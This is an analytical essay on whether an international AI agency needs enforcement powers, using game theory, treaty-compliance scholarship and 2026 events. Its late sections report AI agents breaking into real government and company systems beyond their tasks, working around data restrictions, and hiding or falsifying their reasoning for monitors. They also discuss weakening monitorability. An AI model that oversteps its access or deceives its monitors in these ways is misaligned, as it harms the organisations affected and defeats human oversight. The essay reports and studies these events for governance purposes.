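Officials from other countries review each government's work. They check its laws against 40 recommendations and use 11 intended outcomes to judge whether those laws are effective. Since 2010 FATF has published two lists of countries with serious weaknesses, updating them three times a year. Countries on the "grey" list have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring. The "black" list is for the highest-risk countries, and FATF may urge its members to take countermeasures against them.

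FATF's lists don't legally bind private banks, but banks tend to charge customers from listed countries more and delay their transactions because dealing with them is riskier. This hurts the listed country's own banks, which then have good reason to press their government for reform. The Security Council has also given some of FATF's recommendations legal weight by including them in resolutions on terrorist financing.

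In the Microsoft collection, Morse calls this market pressure "extremely effective" at getting countries to comply, citing her own book, *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). Trager and colleagues cite FATF's count that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The rise supports Morse's view, but the figures cover all countries, so they do not separate the effect of the lists from that of peer review, technical help or self-interest. Ho and colleagues note that many governments adopt the standards because they think them useful. Trager and colleagues add that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to measure. There is therefore much better evidence that FATF changes governments' rules than that it reduces crime.

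It is unclear who would fill the banks' role in AI. Insurers, investors and cloud companies might all avoid Country A if an agency listed it, but none has the banks' established routine for treating listed countries as risky. Listing also works slowly. It could lead Country A to build a competent regulator over several years, but it would do almost nothing about a training run already under way. Listing would have the least effect on a country whose market is too important to leave.

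### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues, a group of academics, policy researchers and Microsoft staff, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries and their regulators, and leave national authorities to inspect companies. The proposal combines parts of the aviation and financial models with trade controls.

To earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt the organisation's standards and show that it could enforce them. In one proposed version of this scheme, the country's regulator would license the development and release of large models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. The proposal's example limits are 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for a training run and 1,000 specialised chips for a data centre. Under the proposal, regulators would adjust the training limit over time, because better algorithms get more out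 of the same computation.

Certified countries would penalise uncertified ones through trade. They would refuse products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to them. In a stronger version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. International penalties usually fail because each government hopes that another will take on the burden of imposing them. These restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to coordinate to lift them.

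The stronger version is also more fragile, and governments would need more political will to launch it. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few large markets left, many others could follow. As some evidence for linking agreements to trade, they cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that those with trade or financial enforcement were the most likely to succeed. But states may be more willing to attach trade penalties to goals they already share, which could partly explain that success.

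In Country A, the international organisation would enter the data centre only if the government invited it. The national regulator should have noticed the run and stopped it. If it had ignored the run, the organisation could withdraw the country's certificate, and every other member would have to restrict trade with Country A. Governments may find this easier to accept than foreign inspectors, because the national regulator would shield the company's secrets from international staff. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, which would spare them the cost of building a technical agency.

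The drawback is that the organisation would judge a regulator's general performance and could easily miss a single run. Even if it found out, it might hesitate to decertify a whole country over one company. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so Country A could also move the project into its defence ministry. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods. They still thought states could agree on the structure within six months of a summit, and pointed out that governments negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month in 1944. Those talks took place towards the end of a world war, though, among countries that mostly wanted the same thing.

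### Four possible institutions

Ho and colleagues asked more broadly what international institutions might do about advanced AI. They listed eight functions and grouped them into four model institutions.

| Institution | Main work | Examples it could follow | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little existing research; political pressure |
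| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | ICAO, FATF, IAEA | Keeping up with the technology; persuading states to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or obtain advanced AI and give more countries access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous capabilities; poor infrastructure in countries that need help |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading safety researchers compute and access to models | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Companies' reluctance to share models; drawing researchers away from them |

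The UN's scientific panel now does much of the work that Ho and colleagues had in mind for the commission. Only the governance organisation would have powers like those of an enforcement body, and they were cautious about those powers. They judged monitoring clearly useful for managing rivalry between states, which may be tempted to undercut each other's rules. They marked it "maybe" for making AI development safe more generally, and saw no need for it in harmonising regulation. The power an agency needs therefore depends on the problem states want it to solve.

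None of their eight functions is to punish anyone, though controlling inputs such as chips, models and data comes closest. Instead, they looked for ways to make membership attractive, such as access to the collaborative's AI systems or to computing resources. The IAEA is based on a similar exchange, in which states accept inspections and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. Access to AI systems or computing resources would mean more to a country without frontier developers than to the United States or China.

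### Which powers need a new agency

Collecting reports does not need a new agency. According to Microsoft, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had begun work by 2024 on monitoring how AI companies apply a voluntary code agreed by the G7. The OECD or the UN could also receive declarations from governments and recommend a response to a breach. Most monitoring can stay with national regulators, since they have legal authority over the companies and data centres on their territory. A register of chips would need one central office, but the countries that make and export the chips could set it up together.

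Penalties do not require a new agency either, because governments already control their markets, export licences and courts, and the Security Council already exists. An agency that could impose fines would still rely on governments to collect them. Physical prevention also belongs with national authorities, unless states give an international body a monopoly on advanced AI.

The case for a global body is strongest for verification and for finding breaches. The United States and China are each unlikely to accept the word of the other's regulator that no company there has exceeded a limit. Each would want to check for itself or have an inspector that neither controls do it. Two rivals can inspect each other under a bilateral treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles, and this is simpler while only two countries matter. A standing international inspectorate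 becomes more useful as more countries become able to train dangerous models, because the number of separate agreements grows quickly and smaller states cannot afford their own inspectors.

The agency in the escalation argument could therefore be smaller than its name suggests. It would need inspectors with a right of access agreed in advance, a way to reach findings that Country A's allies could not easily block, and member states already committed to acting on those findings.

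## When talks are enough and when they fail

Step 4 of the escalation argument, that talks will stop being enough once the risks have grown, is based on the history of nuclear weapons. Political scientists can test it more generally with the theory of cooperation, which uses game theory to work out when self-interested states will keep an agreement that nobody can enforce. According to this theory, that depends more on what a state would gain by breaking the agreement than on how dangerous the subject is.

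### Agreements that nobody wants to break

Suppose two governments want to warn each other about AI incidents, but each writes its reports in a format that the other's software can't read. Each would get a benefit worth 3 a year if they used the same format, but gets only 1 if they use different ones. Once they agree on a format, a government that switches alone drops from 3 to 1, so it has no reason to cheat and nobody has to watch it.

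Talks are enough to solve what game theorists call a coordination problem, where every country wants to follow the same rule as the others and none gains by breaking it. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) gives technical standards as an example of an agreement with no enforcement problem.

The talks may still be difficult. If each government has already paid for software built around its own format, each will want the other to change. But the government that loses that argument still does better by adopting the other's format than by keeping its own.

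Much of the current international work on AI is of this kind, including shared definitions, common testing methods and the incident channel between the United States and China. Companies lose little by using the same test to measure a danger. But if a standard also limits how much danger to allow, a company whose model fails the test has to hold it back and may fall months behind a competitor, and its government may fall months behind a rival country.

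### When each side gains by cheating

Now suppose that Country A and Country B each have a leading AI company, and agree that neither company will release a model before it has finished a long set of safety tests. Each government can keep the agreement or quietly let its company skip the tests. The payoffs to Country A in each period might be:

| | Country B complies | Country B cheats |
|---|---|---|
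| **Country A complies** | 3 (R) | 0 |
| **Country A cheats** | 5 (T) | 1 (P) |

If Country B complies, Country A gets 5 (T) by cheating and 3 (R) by complying. If Country B cheats, Country A gets 1 (P) by cheating too and 0 by complying. Cheating is better for Country A either way, and the same is true for Country B. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although both would rather have 3.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. More discussion doesn't solve it, because even if the two governments understand each other perfectly, agree about the danger and sign an agreement in good faith, each still has a reason to break it.

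Cooperation is more likely if the countries face the dilemma repeatedly, since each can then threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. Whether the threat works depends on how much a government cares about the future and how soon it would be caught cheating. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a government gives to a payoff one period from now compared with the same payoff today. With δ = 0.8, a benefit of 10 next period is worth the same as 8 today.

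Suppose that Country B notices cheating after k periods and then never cooperates again. A government that complies gets R in every period. A government that cheats gets T for k periods and P in every period after that. Adding up each stream of payoffs with its discounts shows that compliance pays when

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Complying is the better choice only if the left-hand side exceeds the right-hand side. The top of the fraction is what a country gains each period by cheating undetected, and the bottom is what it loses each period once the other side finds out and stops cooperating. With the payoffs in the table, the fraction is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. If detection takes three periods, δ^k is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so complying is slightly better. If it takes four, δ^k falls to 0.410 and cheating is better.

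A country that always complies gets total payoffs worth 15 in today's terms. Cheating is worth 14.8 if the other side takes three periods to notice and 16.8 if it takes four. One more period of undetected cheating is therefore enough to undo the agreement, even though neither government's goals have changed.

### What verification and sanctions change

Verification reduces k, the number of periods it takes to find a breach. If an inspectorate finds a breach in three periods instead of four, this agreement holds without any added penalty, because the prospect of losing the other country's cooperation is enough to deter cheating.

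Sanctions lower the bar. Suppose that other states also impose a penalty that cuts the cheater's payoff by 2, from 1 to −1, in every period after they catch it. The bar then drops to 2/6, or about 0.333. Compliance is now the better choice at k = 4 as well, since 0.410 is above the bar.

Both remedies can fail when the prize for cheating is bigger. If being the only cheater is worth 11 instead of 5, perhaps because the first country to deploy a very capable model would take most of the market, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the same sanction lowers it only to about 0.67.

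| Payoff for cheating alone | Sanction | Bar | Longest delay at which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0.50 | 3 periods |
| 5 | 2 a period | 0.33 | 4 periods |
| 11 | none | 0.80 | 1 period (exactly break-even) |
| 11 | 2 a period | 0.67 | 1 period |

With the larger prize, the agreement fails at k = 2 with or without the sanction, because δ^k is then only 0.64. A stiffer sanction would help, but the size needed rises quickly with the detection delay, from 2.5 at two periods to about 9.5 at four.

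A government's patience matters as much as either remedy. With the original payoffs and no sanction, a government with a discount factor of 0.9 would comply even if detection took six periods, while one with a discount factor of 0.7 would comply only if detection took one period. A government that expects the AI race to be decided within a few years has little reason to care about cooperation after that, so it would behave like an impatient one.

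All of this assumes that the other side can still respond. Suppose that cheating gives Country A such a large lead that it receives 4 per period even after Country B stops cooperating. Compliance yields only 3, so cheating is better in every period, however quickly Country B notices once the lead is secure. A large enough sanction could in principle reduce the value of cheating below 3, but a country with a decisive economic or military lead may be able to ignore it. Inspectors could then help prevent such a lead rather than deter cheating, but only if they found the breach early enough for others to stop it.

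The political scientist James Fearon noted a version of this problem in civil wars. Threats to retaliate may not hold a power-sharing deal together, because a faction that seizes power can permanently weaken the others before they respond. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), he also derived a condition equivalent to the one above, treating time as continuous and k as a "detection lag".

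The model's numbers are invented for illustration. Nobody knows the real payoffs, detection is uncertain, and governments do not fully control their companies. Permanently ending cooperation is also the harshest response available, and most governments would eventually forgive, which would make cheating more attractive than it is in the model. Only the direction of each effect, not its size, carries over to real agreements.

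### Growing danger can make an agreement easier to keep

The model only partly supports step 4. If an unrestrained race becomes more dangerous for everyone in it, P falls, which makes compliance more attractive. With P at −3 instead of 1, the threshold for compliance drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and the agreement survives a delay of six periods. Under Fearon's condition too, the worse off states would be without cooperation, the easier an agreement is to enforce.

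If a government believed that skipping safety tests would probably harm its own population, T would fall too. Once T is below R, a country no longer gains by cheating, even in the short run, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem. Each country would then comply as long as it expected the other to. Talks and some evidence of the other side's conduct might be enough without sanctions.

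A growing reward for cheating undermines talks. More capable AI could raise both the danger and the reward, since a model that can find weaknesses in an enemy's computers is both dangerous and valuable. Whether step 4 is true then depends on which of the two the governments concerned believe is growing faster. A government that thinks its own company can manage the danger will focus mostly on the reward.

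A better argument for step 4 rests on the payoff missing from the formula, the 0 that a country gets when it complies and its rival cheats. If that payoff fell from 0 to −100, a would-be cheater's incentives would stay the same, but the other country would lose much more if it trusted its rival wrongly. It would therefore want inspectors before it signed anything. Greater danger makes a failure of talks more harmful even when it doesn't make one more likely.

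### Why states break treaties

If treaties are mostly prisoner's dilemmas, states ought to break the ones without penalties fairly often. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that they don't, and that when they do, greed is seldom the reason. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, traced most breaches to three other causes:

- The wording is ambiguous, and governments can read it differently in good faith.
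- The state lacks the money, staff or expertise to do what it promised.
- The changes take time, so a snapshot taken too early shows a breach that will soon disappear.

Trade law provides a good example of ambiguity. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbade import quotas, so American lawyers arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". It is hard to say whether this broke the agreement. A company could similarly try to get around a rule for AI training runs above a certain size by training a model just below the limit and then improving it by other means.

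Governments are most often unable to comply with a treaty when it requires them to control private companies. A state can stop its own army from testing a bomb by giving an order, but it needs laws, regulators and technical staff to change what companies do. If a country lacked these, fining it under an AI treaty would not provide them.

Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred to manage compliance through clearer rules, technical and financial help, openness about what each state is doing, and persistent demands for explanations. Once a government runs out of excuses, it has to either obey the rule or openly defy it, and even powerful states find open defiance uncomfortable. They regarded sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, but accepted them for egregious cases.

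Chayes and Chayes also thought a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance. Most drivers on American highways go somewhat over the speed limit, and the police tolerate it if the excess is small. Chayes and Chayes expected governments to be stricter about security treaties, where the stakes are higher, but they found that even there the United States had put up with many alleged Soviet violations without leaving the treaties.

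They acknowledged that nobody can count all the occasions on which states obeyed international law, so they treated the tendency to comply as a useful working assumption that statistics could not confirm. In support, they pointed out that governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests and that officials then follow the rules as a matter of routine.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties but disputed that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that rehearses fully, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which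 treaties to sign, and if they can't enforce a demanding one, they will sign one that asks for little more than they would have done anyway.

Downs and colleagues defined the "depth" of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what a state would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and can punish cheating by raising tariffs again. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

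They found some support in trade. As GATT grew into the World Trade Organization and required more of its members, governments also strengthened its enforcement. A country that lost a dispute under GATT could block the ruling, while under the WTO retaliation was to follow almost automatically if the country neither changed its policy nor provided compensation. They also pointed to the naval limits agreed in Washington after the First World War, which were demanding for their time. Japan, Italy and the United States all built ships above the permitted size, and neither vague wording nor a lack of capacity explains these violations.

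Their case has weak points. They conceded that some deep cuts in American and Soviet arms around the end of the Cold War came without enforcement provisions, but argued that the cuts might have been less of a sacrifice than they appeared because the Soviet system was collapsing. That may be right, but it shows that a treaty's depth is hard to measure, because depth depends on what a state would have done without the treaty. They also granted that new technology, changing prices and new ideas had done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

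Fearon also objected that if weak enforcement were keeping states from much better agreements, their leaders should know it and be looking for ways to enforce more. Downs and colleagues had not shown that American and Soviet leaders felt this way about arms control.

The two camps drew different lessons from the same success. Between 1954 and 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with poor results, because nobody could see what a captain did in mid-ocean. In 1978 they agreed to require separate ballast tanks on new tankers, so that oil and ballast water would not mix. Almost every owner complied. Chayes and Chayes stressed that the new rule was easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues stressed that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to its operator of about $20,000 a day. In the model, the tank rule shortened k and the threat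 of detention lowered the bar, so we can't conclude from this case that either would have been enough alone. The case does suggest that states should look for AI rules whose violations are easy to see, even if a different rule would match the danger more closely.

For AI, the objection from Downs and colleagues is the more important of the two. Under the White House accord of September 2026, the companies promised some things that they were already doing, so if they all keep the accord, that will be weak evidence that they would keep a promise to delay a profitable model by six months. Incapacity is also least plausible as an excuse in the countries that host frontier companies, where the danger is greatest, because they are among the richest and most technically capable in the world. Help and patience are suitable for a government that can't test AI models, but they would do little about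 one that conceals a training run.

Chayes and Chayes are still right that someone has to tell these cases apart. A body that treated every late report as cheating would soon lose its members. Verification also helps with this, because inspectors can find out whether a government misunderstood a rule, couldn't carry it out or never meant to.

### Lasting agreements are harder to reach

Fearon thought most international problems are both coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas, so it is a mistake to sort them into one type or the other. States first have to choose one of many possible agreements, and they disagree about which is best. Once they have agreed, they are tempted to cheat. For example, two governments might both prefer a limit on AI development to an open race, but the one ahead wants to keep its lead while the one behind wants time to catch up.

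How an agreement divides the gains affects whether it will hold. In the earlier example, each country got 3 from compliance. If one country bargains its way to 4 and leaves the other with 2, the total is the same, but the bar for the other country rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and it will comply only if detection takes a single period. With an even split, the agreement would hold even if detection took three periods. Hard bargaining can therefore produce an agreement that needs much more inspection.

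Fearon's main finding is that states that place more value on the future can take longer to reach an agreement. A state that expects to live with an agreement for decades has more reason to hold out for better terms. Patience also makes cheating less attractive, which is why earlier writers had assumed that it made cooperation more likely. Fearon modelled the negotiation as a contest in which each side waits for the other to give way and both lose out until there is a deal. In one numerical case, each side loses five times as much per year without a deal as it would by accepting the worse terms instead of the better ones. If both discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the average delay in the slowest version of the contest is one year. Halving the discount rate doubles the delay to two years.

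Governments often hold out in negotiations. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, they made the key concessions only in 1967, when the American negotiators' authority was about to expire. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued against giving up America's greater military potential, because the Soviet economy could not match the effort indefinitely. A government that expects to win the AI race has the same reason to delay a treaty, even if the race is costly and the government would honor any treaty it signed.

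The result is less certain when negotiators can propose any compromise instead of choosing between two fixed deals. In some bargaining models they then agree immediately, and in others only after long delays. When many countries negotiate, a state that holds out also risks the rest going ahead without it. This risk puts pressure on most governments, but little on those whose participation the others need, such as the United States and China in a treaty on frontier AI.

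An agency meant to last is therefore harder to negotiate than a temporary arrangement. States could reduce the stakes by agreeing on rules for a few years at a time. But a short agreement also gives them less future cooperation to lose if they break the rules, so it would depend more on detecting violations quickly or on strong sanctions.

Fearon expected that if governments thought a serious deal would be unenforceable, they would sign vague texts, discuss how monitoring might work, or not negotiate at all. The Paris Call and similar declarations are vague, but they would look much the same if governments did not yet think the danger worth a serious deal. Their vagueness alone therefore doesn't show that a lack of enforcement is the obstacle.

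### What states gain from a central body

Koremenos and colleagues warned against equating centralisation with central enforcement. States can centralise information gathering, bargaining or dispute settlement and still handle punishment themselves. Members of the International Monetary Fund rely on it for figures on one another's payments. The World Trade Organization judges whether a country has broken the rules but leaves retaliation to the injured country.

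If we assume that states design institutions to solve particular problems, a simple agreement may be enough when they can already see what others are doing and have good reason to cooperate. A central body is more useful when many countries are involved, when those countries differ greatly in resources and information, or when it is hard to tell who is complying. Uncertainty about compliance is especially damaging in a prisoner's dilemma, because threatening to punish cheating does little to deter it if states can't recognise when it happens.

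Koremenos and colleagues measured the severity of an enforcement problem by the lowest discount factor at which cooperation can survive. In the example with T at 5, this minimum is about 0.79 when the detection delay is three periods. It falls to 0.5 when the delay is one period, so even a fairly impatient government would comply. A body that only sped up detection could therefore make a severe problem moderate.

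Koremenos and colleagues pointed out that an institution built on sanctions lasts only if the members who have to apply them have their own reasons to do so. In the model, the sanction of 2 is certain. If a would-be cheater saw only a 50% chance of it, the bar would fall to 0.4 instead of one third. The agreement would still hold at a delay of four periods, but barely.

They also expected states to restrict membership more tightly as the enforcement problem grows. To punish one member for cheating, the others may have to suspend cooperation among themselves, so states may prefer a small group of partners they trust. This works if members can keep the benefits within the group, as in a military alliance, but works badly if outsiders can undo what the members achieve.

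### When the weakest participant decides the outcome

In what economists call weakest-link problems, the result depends on whoever does least. A dyke around an island protects everyone only as well as its lowest section, and a disease survives as long as one country fails to stamp it out. Some AI dangers may work the same way. If one developer lost control of a system that could copy itself across the internet, or let criminals steal a model capable of designing a biological weapon, every other developer's precautions might make little difference.

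In a pure weakest-link problem, one country's failure removes the whole benefit, so an acceptable average level of compliance is not enough. Pollution is different, because nine countries out of ten can still achieve most of the benefit. Suppose that each of ten countries has a 95 per cent chance of keeping an essential safety rule in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep it is only about 60 per cent, compared with about 86 per cent for three countries.

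A weakest-link problem, in which every country suffers if one fails, is not always a prisoner's dilemma, because each country may gladly comply as long as it trusts the rest. The danger is that doubt about one country makes the others stop trying. Verification can then hold an agreement together by reassuring the countries that comply. How to deal with the weakest country depends on why it is weak. If it lacks inspectors or secure data centres, it needs help, which richer countries have an interest in paying for. If it attracts AI companies by promising lax rules, it gains from being the weakest link, and other countries would have to take that gain away.

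Talks are likely to fail soonest where a single breach could do irreversible harm, the reward for a breach is large, and some capable country is unwilling to comply. If the risks become more concentrated, which is the advisory body's second condition, fewer developers would be able to break an agreement in a way that causes the harm. But those developers are also likely to have the most to gain from cheating and to be in the countries that are hardest to punish.

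## What level of risk would justify a stronger body

The advisory body gave examples of developments that might justify an agency with enforcement powers. One was the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain. Another was the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, a company or a state. It also mentioned signs of "superintelligence", which usually means AI that far surpasses people in almost every field, and wrote that the AI of 2024 had not reached it.

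The final United Nations report contains no test for any of these. The members left that work for later and wanted risk thresholds to be among the first topics of the policy dialogue. A usable threshold needs something measurable and someone governments trust to judge the result. Governments also have to decide whether they are more afraid of paying for an unnecessary agency after a false alarm or of missing a real danger and having no agency to deal with it.

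### How likely the danger has to be

Governments will rarely be certain that AI has crossed a threshold, so they need to know what probability of danger is enough. Suppose there is a probability p of a disaster that would do harm L. An agency would prevent a share e of that harm. It would also cost C in money, slower research and lost national control, whether or not the danger turned out to be real. Without the agency, the expected harm is p × L. With it, the expected harm is p × (1 − e) × L, plus the cost C. The agency is worth having if

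p > C / (e × L).

Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would cost 100 and an agency costing 1 would prevent a fifth of the damage. The agency is worth its cost only if the probability of disaster is above 5 per cent. If it would prevent only a twentieth of the damage, the probability has to be above 20 per cent. Two governments can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about the agency. A government that expects little from inspectors can reasonably demand much stronger evidence than one that trusts them. Cheaper steps need less evidence, so states could start drafting rules at a lower probability than they would require for a full inspectorate.

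### Systems that nobody can contain or control

Containing an AI system means keeping it inside the computers and networks its operators chose. Controlling it means getting it to do what they want and to stop when they tell it to. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) separated the two after AI agents got out of several tests and into real systems in the summer of 2026. Testers can measure containment by counting how often a model reaches something outside its test environment, and control by counting how often it breaks its instructions and how often a monitor catches it.

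Some of the 2026 incidents began as tests of hacking ability, for which staff had switched off the usual safeguards. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

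The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, intentionally gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

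*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes similar cases at OpenAI, drawn from press reports. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-year. Another agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. In July the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI admitted a further intrusion on 20 September.

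On 9 October, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

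These cases are better evidence that containment was poor than that the systems could not be contained. When a model reaches the internet through a connection somebody left open, that does not show it could get through a closed one. After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor runs in real time. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute could resume most of its work by 1 October. OpenAI's record is less reassuring, because the September intrusion came weeks after the company announced new safeguards.

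We learn more about control from the incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) blamed poor operational security, but it also found that the models showed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A better-configured network would not remove either fault.

Developers therefore rely on monitors, often AI models themselves, that read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and try to block harmful steps before they take effect. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models before release and reported their findings for AISI on 2 December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make an agent possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

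A good test result is weaker evidence of safety when monitoring gets worse. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a new model is uncontrollable, and has a test that catches 90 per cent of uncontrollable models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. If the model fails, the chance rises to about 16 per cent. That is above the 5 per cent threshold in the earlier example, though more than four in five such alarms would be false. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. Now suppose models get better at hiding what they do, and the test catches only half of the uncontrollable ones. Testers would then see fewer alarms even though the models were no safer, and a pass would lower the chance only to 1.1 per cent.

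Some staff at the leading companies think the problem is already serious. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. Some insiders thought they could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models.

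These accounts are anonymous and include no published test results, so outsiders cannot tell how bad the failures were. But the sources know about models that few outsiders have seen, and their description fits what Taylor and colleagues found. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. AISI (2026) likewise warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks now emerge earlier, during development. If governments tied a threshold to public release, they would miss those risks.

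Developers still mostly judge their own models, and they miss things. In its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic overlooked a set containing an incident from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. OpenAI did not notice its agents' intrusions at the two US agencies; researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered them. AISI is more independent, but it relies on companies for access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from AISI. It was Anthropic's second such refusal in a month. AISI also does not seek the power to impose requirements on developers.

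A false alarm about losing control of an AI system would delay useful models and could expose trade secrets to inspectors for no benefit. Failing to detect a real loss of control could lead to permanent damage if nobody could shut the system down afterwards. Governments that take this possibility seriously should tolerate many false alarms.

AI has arguably crossed this threshold as the advisory body's members worded it, since they require only the prospect of a system that nobody can stop. By late 2026, people inside two leading developers were warning of that prospect, and a government institute had found that oversight was getting harder. The strictest reading requires that somebody has built such a system, and there is no public evidence of one. The loosest reading requires only that people cannot fully control AI. The members cannot have meant that, because their body wrote in 2024 that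 nobody understood AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs, and they still declined to recommend an agency.

### Systems that nobody can trace

Investigators could measure traceability by recording how often they can identify who built and who operates a system involved in a serious incident, and how long that takes. In the 2026 incidents, investigators or the companies eventually traced the systems to Anthropic or OpenAI, so by that measure AI has not crossed the second threshold.

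According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August about the June break-in at Medicare but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later, it published a list of incidents that omitted the case. Australia could attribute the intrusion largely because OpenAI eventually admitted it. A criminal group running a stolen model would have no reason to admit an intrusion.

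The wording also leaves open whom investigators must be able to trace. If a gang uses a model that anyone can download, investigators may know which company built it but never find out who ran it. Hackers hid their identities long before modern AI, so the threshold would mean little if an unknown operator were enough to meet it. A stricter version would require a system that keeps itself running without any operator, which none of the 2026 cases involved.

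Police forces and intelligence services would probably judge whether anybody could trace a system, and they disagree even about who carried out ordinary cyberattacks. If they wrongly concluded that a system was untraceable, governments might restrict freely available models or demand proof of identity from everyone who rents computing power. If they failed to recognize a system that really was untraceable, attacks could continue with nobody to sue, arrest or sanction.

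States that waited for this threshold would get an inspectorate when it was least useful. Inspectors need a company to question and a site to visit, and with a truly untraceable system they would have neither. An agency could help beforehand by tracking chips or checking how well developers protect their models from theft, but it could do much less once such a system was running.

### Signs of superintelligence

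Governments do not agree on what superintelligence means. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. According to Görgen, the order defines the new term exactly as the law already defines the old one. Under that definition, any AI system is superintelligent, however limited it is. The order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose another definition to Congress.

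If superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people in virtually every field, even the companies' internal models have not reached it, Mills reports. But the advisory body's threshold is much lower, requiring only indications that AI systems have qualities that "suggest the emergence" of superintelligence. An Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to do for more than 150 years. People could disagree about whether AI has now crossed the threshold, depending on whether they see great ability in one field as a sign that superintelligence is coming or want to see ability across many fields.

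Another possible measure is how much AI research AI systems can do, because AI might advance very quickly if systems could improve their successors without people. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

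OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), examined where the company's agents still performed unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

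These are OpenAI's own tasks and measurements, and they cover a few hours' work at a time. An agent could do every such task well and still be poor at choosing which experiments to run. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, found a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced.

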